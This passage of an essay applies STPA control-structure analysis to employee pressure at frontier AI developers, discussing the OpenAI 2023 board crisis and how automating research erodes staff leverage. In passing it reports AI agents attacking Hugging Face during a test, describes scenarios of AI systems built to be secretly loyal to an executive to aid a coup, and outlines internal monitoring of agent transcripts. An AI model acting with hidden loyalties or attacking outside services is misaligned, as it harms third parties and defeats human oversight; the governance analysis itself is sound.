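2. Draw the control structure, with the controllers, their control actions and the feedback they receive.
3. Find the unsafe control actions, which are those that lead to a hazard in some context.
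4. Find the scenarios that could cause each unsafe control action, or could stop people or machines from carrying out a safe one.

The handbook's main example is the automatic brake on an airliner. The brake computer can create a hazard by not braking after landing, by braking too late, by releasing the brakes before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed, or by braking during take-off. According to Leveson and Thomas, these illustrate the only four types of unsafe control action: an action can be withheld, given at the wrong time, kept up for the wrong length of time, or given in the wrong context.

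Engineers have to state the context of each unsafe action, because braking, for example, is dangerous during take-off but essential on landing. The context must be the aircraft's actual state. If the computer brakes during take-off because it has wrongly registered a landing, that error is a cause and belongs in the fourth step.

In one of the handbook's scenarios, the anti-skid system briefly stops the wheels after touchdown. The sensors correctly report a wheel speed of zero, so the computer treats the aircraft as stopped and doesn't brake, even though no part has failed. An engineer might require the computer to check a second measure of speed before it treats the aircraft as stopped.

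STPA is a worst-case method. An analyst records an unsafe action even if it is unlikely or a backup exists, because the aim is to find behaviour worth preventing.

### What published diagrams include

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA and two related methods to a typical frontier developer that uses an AI coding agent internally. Its description of the developer is based on published safety policies, risk reports and laws. The paper lists fifteen controllers, six of them human. One is "reporting employees", meaning anyone at the company who can report worrying behaviour by a model.

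The only action these employees can take is to submit reports. The researchers found no channel in the published material through which someone who submits a report would hear back. California's SB 53 narrows this gap somewhat by requiring large developers to send monthly updates to covered employees who report anonymously.

The study's STPA diagram is much simpler. It shows a safety oversight team, a software engineer and the AI agent, all acting on the company's code. It leaves out management, so it can't show staff putting pressure on managers.

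Carlucci and colleagues also found that the published material names an executive who can allow temporary internal use of a model before an audit is complete. The material mentions a power to pause or restrict a model but doesn't identify who holds it. Employees who wanted a pause might not know whom to write to.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) covers a simpler arrangement in which people supervise a system that contains an AI. Staff can be those supervisors, but the analysis leaves out the layers of management and regulation above them. The researchers also acknowledge that they have not fully dealt with systems that have no single controller, and several hundred people signing a letter fits that description.

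Neither study shows staff controlling management, and no published control structure for an AI company seems to do so. The closest precedent is a general diagram in Leveson's 2012 book *Engineering a Safer World*, which places unions beside regulators, insurers and courts, above company management. A union is easier to represent in such a diagram than a group of researchers, because it has officers, a contract and sometimes explicit powers, like those of the coal miners' safety committees.

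Leveson and Thomas discuss social controls mainly as ways for an organisation to influence its staff. They write that incentives can partly control how people behave. They also suggest that an engineering company should have "independent paths for elevating technical risk", so that a warning doesn't depend on one manager passing it on.

### Three ways to draw the staff

#### As a feedback channel

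An analyst can draw everything employees do as feedback to managers, the board and regulators. Such a diagram makes gaps in communication easy to see. For example, a diagram of the Challenger launch decision would show no arrow from the worried engineers to the launch director.

It also fits the handbook's definition of control. Leveson and Thomas say that control involves more than being able to influence somebody. It also involves pursuing a goal, usually supervising others, and having authority. A pilot who declares an emergency will get a response from air traffic controllers but does not control them.

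They add that mislabelling a control action as feedback usually does little harm, because the fourth step also looks for missing and delayed feedback. That is true of a warning that staff give too late or never give, but less true of a threat to resign, because a board that gives in to one may have fully understood the situation. If an analyst recorded the threat as misleading feedback, the obvious remedy would be to give the board better information, which might not help.

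#### As a controller

Staff can also be represented as a controller whose control actions are letters, refusals to do particular work, threats to leave and resignations. Their process model is what they believe about the AI system, management and one another, and Granovetter's thresholds serve as their decision rule.

This diagram leads the analyst to ask what the staff know, when they would act, and whether their actions could conflict with the board's. Its main weakness is that a single box labelled "staff" suggests they all agree. Splitting the box into safety testers, other researchers and senior managers would help, though people within each group would still disagree.

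The employees' box is also awkward to place, because height in these diagrams represents authority. It is better to leave it near the bottom and draw an upward control arrow in a style that marks it as an exception. Placing it above the board would falsely show employees as having authority over the board.

#### As an outside influence

Control structures can include inputs that are neither control nor feedback. An analyst could put staff pressure in this category, along with investors' demands and press coverage, and ask whether the board could withstand all of them at once. Such a scenario is realistic, because several pressures reached OpenAI's board together in November 2023.

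However, the diagram treats employees as an outside disturbance and leaves out what they believe. The analyst would therefore have no reason to find out why the staff objected or what the board had told them. The remedies would tend to make the board better at resisting its employees, including when the employees were right.

### One structure with two kinds of line

The table describes a structure for a frontier developer that combines the first two drawings. Solid lines show links that rest on law, contract or the company's own rules, and dashed lines show influence that nobody has assigned.

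| From | To | What passes between them | Line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators and attorneys general | Board and management | Penalties, conditions on approval | Solid, control |
| Board | Chief executive | Appointment, dismissal, orders to halt a release | Solid, control |
| Management | Staff | Tasks, promotion, dismissal | Solid, control |
| Staff | AI model | Training, testing, shutdown | Solid, control |
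| AI model | Staff | Test results, activity logs | Solid, feedback |
| Staff | Management, board, regulators | Test reports, anonymous reports, protected disclosures | Solid, feedback |
| Staff | Board and management | Threats to leave, refusal of work | Dashed, control |
| Investors | Board and management | Threats to sue or withhold money | Dashed, control |
| Rival employers | Staff | Job offers | Dashed, other input |
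| Board and management | Staff | Reasons for major decisions, notice of releases | Usually no duty to provide it |

The last row is easy to miss in a standard diagram, which mostly shows information flowing up from staff. Staff who act as controllers need feedback about the board and management, but most companies have no duty to provide it.

Leveson and Thomas describe a flight simulator in Austria whose brake pedals kept breaking, although the same pedals lasted in real aircraft. A real aircraft's nose dips slightly as it stops, but the simulator's did not. Without that cue, pilots pressed harder and longer than they needed to. Employees who can't tell whether anyone has understood their objection might also push harder than necessary.

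### A threat to leave, taken through the four types

The analysis starts with the losses to prevent. Suppose these are mass death or injury caused by an AI model, and the permanent loss of people's ability to correct such systems. Two hazards could lead to these losses. The company might use or release a model whose dangers its safeguards do not cover, or the people with authority over the company might be unable to stop dangerous work.

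The choice of losses affects the rest of the analysis. Carlucci and colleagues took the developer's point of view, so their six losses include trade secrets, reputation and shareholder value. They point out that society is a higher-level stakeholder with losses of its own. If an analyst counted only lost revenue, almost any credible threat to leave would look unsafe, including one that prevented a disaster.

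With the broader losses, the action "threaten collective departure" is unsafe in at least four contexts.

| Type | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Withheld | Staff make no threat when management is about to release a model that its safeguards can't contain |
| Given in the wrong context | Staff threaten to leave when the board is acting to stop a real danger |
| Given too late | Staff threaten to leave only after the dangerous model is out |
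| Withdrawn too soon | Staff drop the threat in return for a promise that management doesn't keep |

Engineers normally turn each unsafe action into a rule for the controller, such as "the computer must not brake during take-off". This doesn't work for employees, because nobody can require them to threaten to resign, and "the staff" is not a body that could accept such a duty. The requirements therefore have to apply to the board and management, who decide what employees know, when they find out, and what happens to those who object.

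#### No threat when one is needed

The simplest cause is missing feedback, because a company may keep a risky design within a small group.

Informed employees may also stay silent. Carlucci and colleagues listed general reasons why an engineer or a safety team might fail to control an AI agent, and several apply equally to employees dealing with their own management. A person may know the safe action but expect it to harm their own interests ("incentive misalignment"), or assume that somebody else will deal with the problem ("diffusion of responsibility"). People may also stop reacting to real alarms after many false ones.

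A requirement could help employees both learn about a model's risks and object to them. Before any release, management would have to give everyone who tested the model the full results and a list of unfinished safeguards. It would also have to pass every written objection, unedited, to the board's safety committee, and it could not dismiss anyone or reduce their shares for objecting. Employees who would not risk their jobs over a launch might still object in writing. If enough of them did, the company's safety would depend less on employees threatening to leave.

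#### A threat against a board that is right

The likely cause here is a wrong process model. Staff who have heard only the chief executive's side may believe the directors are incompetent or malicious. The board and staff then become conflicting controllers, each trying to steer the company in a different direction.

The obvious requirement is that directors give staff a written explanation and the main evidence within a day of dismissing the chief executive or halting a release. Staff could elect five colleagues in advance to read any confidential evidence and tell the others whether it supports the explanation.

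Directors could fairly object that written accusations can lead to lawsuits and that a weak case would look weaker in writing. Some boards also keep a planned dismissal secret so that the chief executive can't stop it. They could still do so under this requirement, because it would apply only after the vote.

Somebody also needs to settle the conflict itself. Leveson and Thomas recommend that an engineering company have a higher authority to decide disputes between a project manager and an independent technical expert. A nonprofit board has nobody above it except courts and attorneys general, who seldom settle disputes within days. The board could name an independent reviewer in advance and ask both sides to take no irreversible step for ten days. Staff would be more likely to wait if they trusted the reviewer and their outside job offers stayed open.

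#### A threat that comes too late

Employees need time to organise a protest. In 2023, OpenAI's staff took about three days, from Friday to Monday, to produce their letter, even though nearly everyone agreed and the whole company was paying attention. A protest that fast would still come too late if employees had less than three days' notice of a release. Many Google employees did not know about the company's classified Pentagon contract or the letter opposing it, so they could not have objected in time.

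A suitable rule would require at least a week between giving testers the final results and releasing the model. It should also cover use inside the company and tests with weakened safeguards, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any release. Delay is a burden on the company, but acting too late can do more harm, because a developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers but can't recall one that other people have downloaded.

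A threat can also come too early. If staff threaten to leave over a rumour that turns out to be false, managers may not believe the next warning. Carlucci and colleagues describe the same problem when a safety team shuts down an AI agent that was working normally.

#### A threat withdrawn on a broken promise

A threat, unlike a resignation, has to be kept up, so its duration matters. Leveson and Thomas describe a common flaw in which a controller treats its last command as having worked. For example, a brake computer might not brake because it treats the brakes as already on. Employees who go back to work after a promise may likewise be wrong to assume that their threat worked.

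To prevent this, any promise that settles a dispute should have a date and a test of whether the company has kept it. An outside assessor should report the result to all the staff. Even then, the staff may find it hard to renew their threat, because the people who organised it may have left and rival employers may have withdrawn their offers. Google's abandoned weapons pledge is an example of this problem. A promise made to an attorney general largely avoids it.

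Staff could also keep a threat to leave in place for too long. If they left after the company had fixed the danger, the company might lose the people who knew how to run the model safely.

### Applying the analysis to November 2023

Whether the OpenAI letter was an unsafe control action depends on whether the board was acting on a real danger, which nobody has established. The analysis is still useful because it shows what would have reduced the risk whichever side was right.

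A standard diagram can already represent part of what happened. The board gave an order that the organisation did not carry out. The fourth step of STPA covers this, since it includes control actions that fail on the way to the process. An analyst looking for causes there would find the lack of a successor and of an explanation. They would also find that the directors had a poor process model of their staff, since Ilya Sutskever had not expected employees to feel strongly either way.

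Drawing staff pressure as an outside influence would shift attention to Microsoft's offer to hire everyone. The board could have tried to get its largest backer to agree beforehand not to recruit staff in bulk during a dispute. Such an agreement might break competition law, and it would weaken any later threat by staff to leave, including one made over a reckless release. A measure that prevents unwarranted threats can therefore make staff more likely to stay silent when a threat is needed. Explaining the board's reasons to staff doesn't have that drawback, because better-informed employees are more likely to judge correctly whether a threat is warranted.

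If the staff are drawn as a controller, their beliefs are harder to model than a brake computer's estimate of whether the runway is wet. The estimate doesn't change the runway, but the staff's fear that the company would collapse was partly self-fulfilling.

Access to the board's reasons might therefore not have been enough. Sutskever and Mira Murati knew the evidence against Altman well, and both ended up supporting his return. The board would also have needed to show staff, on the first day, that the company could keep operating. It could have named a permanent successor who had already accepted the job, confirmed that salaries were safe, and said what would happen to the planned share sale. If the directors could not offer those assurances, they would at least have learned before the vote that their order was likely to fail.

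### Who is responsible for influence nobody assigned?

When Leveson and Thomas analyse organisations, they give every controller a responsibility, the authority to carry it out, and accountability for the result. Employees as a group have none of the three for model releases. If a dangerous release goes ahead and nobody objects, it would be unreasonable to hold 1,000 employees responsible for not making a threat.

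*The role of the STAMP model in the emergence of AI perils*, a 2024 workshop presentation by Chatzimichailidou, Dokas and Guo, proposed using STAMP to trace the decisions of AI systems to specific people or organisations. Adding a box for informal staff pressure to the control structure seems to work against that purpose. It could even help a company avoid blame. Management might list "staff would object" among its safeguards and, after an accident, point out that the testers had seen the results and said nothing.

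Employees influence a company's decisions even when the control structure diagram omits this influence. A diagram of OpenAI in October 2023 with only formal links would have shown clearly that the directors were responsible for supervising the chief executive. But it would have led readers to predict that the directors could replace him, and in practice they lacked the power to do so.

Both sides have a point, and the two kinds of line allow for both. A solid line records a duty, while a dashed line only records that something can happen. The analyst can then check the diagram in two passes:

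1. Remove the dashed lines. Every hazard should still have somebody with the duty and the power to prevent it. If the only thing standing between the company and a reckless release is the hope that staff will protest, the company has a gap to fill.
2. Put the dashed lines back. The analyst then asks whether any of them could defeat a solid one, as staff and investors did at OpenAI.

At OpenAI today, the safety committee's power to halt a release would pass the first check, provided that reports of danger reach the committee. It might not pass the second, because nobody knows whether the committee could hold to its decision if most of the staff and the investors wanted the model released.

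This approach also makes clear who is responsible for the dashed lines. The board is accountable for explaining its decisions, and management is accountable for giving notice and protecting people who object. Employees are not accountable for failing to protest.

Another objection is that the diagram could grow without limit, since journalists, customers and employees' families also influence companies. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that different analysts would draw different structures from the same sources. A reasonable rule is to include an informal link only if it has changed a formal decision or plausibly could. Under this rule, the diagram would include collective threats by staff and pressure from large investors, but usually not a single resignation.

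### Influence that changes over time

A control structure shows which links exist at one moment. The dashed arrow for threats to leave would look the same whether a company's staff were ready to act or had given up.

Leveson and Thomas partly deal with this by asking engineers to record the assumptions behind a design and watch for signs that those assumptions are failing. One assumption might be that testers who see a serious danger will object in time. Warning signs would include less time between test results and release, or fewer written objections while the number of incidents stayed the same.

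System dynamics, a modelling method that Jay Forrester developed at MIT in the 1950s, goes further by representing a situation as quantities that build up or drain away over time, along with the feedback loops and delays that affect them. Here, the quantity could be the number of employees willing to join a threat to leave.

Suppose that 400 of a company's 1,000 researchers are initially willing to leave in protest, and that management gives way only if at least 200 would do so. Management ignores one objection each quarter. Each time, a fifth of the willing employees resign or decide that protest is pointless, while 20 newcomers become willing. The number of willing employees falls to 340 after one quarter and 292 after two. After five quarters it is about 198, too few to make management give way. If nothing else changes, it settles at around 100.

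These numbers are invented, but they illustrate a pattern that would be hard to see in a static diagram. The staff lost their ability to force a decision in little more than a year, although no rule changed and nobody removed a reporting channel. In the model, management might prevent this by meeting some objections. If only a tenth of the willing employees then gave up each quarter, their number would settle at about 200, just enough for a threat to work.

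The results of such a model depend on things nobody has measured, such as how quickly ignored employees give up and whether a concession makes others more willing to object. A modeller can therefore choose figures that produce almost any conclusion, and the output looks more precise than it is. A higher number is also not necessarily safer, because the same 200 people could threaten to leave over a delay.

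STPA is therefore the better starting point. It needs no numbers, and it leads to requirements that a board could adopt now, such as written reasons, a week's notice and outside checks on promises. System dynamics becomes more useful once a company has data. If a company surveyed its staff anonymously each quarter, an analyst could estimate after a few years how fast the number of employees willing to leave over a dangerous release, or over a delay, was changing.

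## Will employees keep this power as AI automates their work?

A threat to quit is effective only while the company needs the people making it. If 200 departures could stop a reckless release today, they may not be enough once AI systems can do most of those people's work. Staff will probably keep some power for as long as humans choose what to research and check the results. But protests by a small minority are likely to lose their effect long before near-unanimous ones do.

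### Refusal as a check on power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, makes this argument about a whole country. It examines how a very small group could use advanced AI to seize power. Even a dictator needs soldiers, civil servants and workers, and any of them can refuse an order or expose it. A leader who replaced them with AI systems loyal to one person would no longer need their cooperation, and a general strike might achieve nothing.

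The same reasoning applies inside an AI company. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a chief executive replaces the staff with obedient AI systems and orders them to build a new generation that is secretly loyal to the executive. Today people would have to do a lot of the technical work, and somebody would probably notice. Staff could also stop knowing what the company has built. Forethought expects companies to restrict access to their most dangerous systems, perhaps until only a few senior people can use them freely. Security would be a good reason for some of these restrictions.

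This argument is about AI that surpasses the best human experts, which the systems of 2025 were far from doing. It also assumes that the AI would obey. Forethought recommends training AI systems to follow the law, refuse to insert secret loyalties and alert independent parties if somebody asks for help with a coup. An AI workforce trained this way might refuse more reliably than frightened employees would, but people have to write those rules and check that the training worked. In another scenario, engineers ask for ethical limits on a system that will replace senior engineers, and management persuades the company that the limits would harm productivity. The finished system then carries out any legal order, however unethical.

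This check can weaken even if nobody is planning a coup. A company that automates its research just to keep up with rivals becomes less dependent on staff who want to delay a launch. It would still depend on chip suppliers, customers and governments, but few of them would know what was happening inside the company.

### How far automation has gone

Most of the evidence comes from the companies, which define and measure automation in their own ways. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, the company's model, Claude, had written more than 80% of the code it was merging, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic counts lines that went into production and that it can trace to Claude. Its leaders have also estimated the share at 90% or more, but that figure includes scripts and experimental code.

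Estimates of how much code AI writes depend heavily on what counts as code. In March 2025 Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Press reports later said he had claimed this was already true at Anthropic, but Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded that it probably wasn't.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a broader measure of all the company's AI research and development. Claude "led" 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. In more than 90% of the work, Claude either led or did large parts of the task under close human direction. It did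 not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

A Chinese report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how Anthropic measured the automation of its work. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. Claude researched how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. Claude therefore helped to assess its own contribution, which is a good reason to want an outside check but doesn't make the result wrong.

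OpenAI announced in September that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company said that people still set research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

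METR provides the best outside evidence, since it had access to Anthropic's internal data. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that Anthropic is developing AI about twice as fast as before, with a wide range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. This included the analysis of bottlenecks, which might have shown which human tasks still hold research back.

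Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold its safety policy sets for dramatic acceleration. The threshold is progress at twice the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses METR's assessment to argue that she thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

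Other results suggest that the companies still need people, especially for judgement:

- Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher had gone down a wrong path and asked its models for a better next step. Its best model in April 2026 beat the human's choice 64% of the time, as judged by another Claude. On 127 moments where the human had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.
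- At OpenAI, more than half of the agents' successful runs on tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, according to a Ukrainian report, Irtafax's *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи*.
- Anthropic's workforce has grown more than fivefold since the end of 2024. Many of the new people don't do research, but Anthropic's research and engineering staff have also grown quickly while Claude took over most of the coding.

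### What a walkout would cost

A standard formula from economics, the Cobb–Douglas production function, gives a rough idea of how automation changes the effect of a walkout:

Y = A^a × L^(1−a)

Here Y is the company's research output, A is AI labour and L is human labour. The exponent a, between 0 and 1, is AI's weight in production. If a is 0.8, 1% more AI labour raises output by about 0.8%, and 1% more human labour raises it by about 0.2%.

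If 95% of the staff leave and the AI labour stays the same, research output falls to 0.05^(1−a) of its old level. The company loses about 91% of its output if a is 0.2, and about 45% if a is 0.8.

| Staff who leave | Fall in output, a = 0.2 | Fall in output, a = 0.5 | Fall in output, a = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 3% | 1% |
| 25% | 21% | 13% | 6% |
| 95% | 91% | 78% | 45% |

Losing 45% of its research would still be a disaster for a company in a close race, but smaller walkouts would stop being an effective threat sooner. Suppose a year's research is worth $10 billion to the company, and the delay that staff want would cost $300 million. If 5% of them leave when a is 0.2, the company loses about $400 million, so it should agree to the delay. When a is 0.8, it loses about $100 million and should refuse. According to the LinkedIn tally, fewer than 10% of the staff at Anthropic, OpenAI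 and Google DeepMind signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and signing a statement is much easier than resigning.

The company could also replace the missing staff with more AI labour. If it lost 95% of its staff, it would need 160,000 times as much AI labour when a is 0.2, which is impossible, but 20 times as much when a is 0.5 and only about 2.1 times as much when a is 0.8. AI labour can more than double within months. OpenAI's research agents did less work than its human researchers in June 2026, but by mid-August they logged 3.1 workdays for every human workday, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). A shortage of computing power could prevent a similar increase during a dispute.

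Having more agents doesn't weaken staff by itself. If a stays at 0.5 and the company quadruples its AI labour, output doubles, and so does the amount of research the company would lose in a walkout. Staff lose power when a rises, as agents take over tasks that only people could do before. AI labour and a are both rising, so it is hard to tell whether the remaining staff are becoming more or less valuable.

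### Why the share of code doesn't reveal AI's weight

Anthropic's 80% is the share of code written by AI. It doesn't imply that a = 0.8, because a measures how much output would change with more or less AI labour.

Suppose agents write all of a company's code, but people must approve every change and can manage only 100 a week. If the agents already propose 300 a week, doubling the number of agents gets no more changes approved, so a is effectively zero even though AI writes all the code. Anthropic has reported a milder version of this problem, with human review becoming a bottleneck. But such bottlenecks can disappear. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes at Anthropic, and the company estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

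Lines of code also vary widely in value. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 of its research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would without AI, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR estimates about a twofold gain in progress. These figures cover different periods and can't be compared exactly, but the gain seems to shrink as the measure gets closer to research results.

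Spending may be a better guide. If the formula is right and a company buys the cheapest mix of human and AI labour, *a* equals AI's share of the combined cost. Among OpenAI researchers who use coding agents, the median uses more than $600 worth a day at the prices outside customers pay, and the 90th percentile more than $7,000. If each researcher costs the company $1 million a year, or about $4,000 per working day, AI's share is 13% for the first and 64% for the second. This range is too wide to support a firm conclusion, and OpenAI's own cost of running the agents is probably lower than its prices. A company could learn more by comparing how much a team's results drop when people take leave with how much they drop when the agents are offline.

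The formula would no longer hold if AI became able to do every research task. A company could then lose all its researchers and carry on, whereas the formula gives zero output when L is zero, for any value of a below 1.

### Would a smaller staff be weaker?

If automation shrinks the workforce, each remaining expert may matter more. When a is 0.8, losing one researcher cuts output by 0.02% if there are 1,000 of them and by 0.4% if there are 50. Fifty people can also meet in one room and agree on a demand without having to find out what hundreds of strangers think.

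But a company can afford to be far more generous to 50 people. Paying each of them $20 million to stay would cost $1 billion, compared with $20 billion for 1,000 people. Management would also choose who remained, and could keep people who tended to agree with it. If other developers automated at the same time, the experts would get fewer rival offers, and the company could hire from the many experienced researchers looking for work. These disadvantages seem larger than the advantages, unless the remaining experts know something nobody else could learn quickly.

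Staff would also keep some influence that doesn't depend on their labour, because they know things that outsiders don't and the public tends to believe them. Evan Hubinger made Jacob Coxon's warning far more powerful by agreeing with it, without having to threaten to leave. Journalists would still want his opinion even if AI could do all of his research.

Employees keep this influence only while they understand what the AI systems are doing, and automation may also erode that understanding. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. One monitoring system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts of their work each week for further automated review and passes about 50 to people. An Anthropic employee said that on days when things break, "I realize I have no idea what I’ve been up to anymore".

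Another employee regretted that people now ask Claude for the small favours they used to ask of colleagues. The employee wrote that those favours had created "a little mutual awareness". Staff who rarely need one another may find it harder to organise a protest, though nobody seems to have tested this.

### Why timing matters for legal protection

If staff are losing bargaining power, their best chance of winning lasting protections is now, while companies still need them. Forethought recommends putting safeguards in place before AI is capable enough to help with a coup, partly because established rules are harder for leaders to remove. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, about 15 months away. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act has been in Congress for more than 18 months without passing.

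OpenAI might miss its target, and a lack of chips, electricity or new ideas might stall progress. In that case staff would keep their power, and early protections would have been less urgent but still useful, since employees already need them. Waiting to secure protections is riskier, because staff who had become easy to replace would have little left to bargain with.

Automation could also weaken existing protections. Under SB 53, a company accused of retaliation could more easily justify a dismissal if it was laying off half the team because AI agents now did the work. Reinstatement would do little for the dismissed employee if the job no longer existed. Fewer people would qualify for SB 53's protection as AI took over managing catastrophic risk.

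As AI automates research, rules that require a company to keep humans informed and involved would remain more effective than rules against dismissal. Forethought recommends that different human teams control different stages of development even when AI could do everything, that many employees have access to the most capable research systems, and that staff keep their influence after the company could replace them. A law might, for instance, require that at least 30 people from several teams see every safety result and be able to contact the regulator directly. Their power to warn would then no longer depend on how much research they did. Companies would object to the cost and the risk of leaks, and all 30 people could still stay silent.
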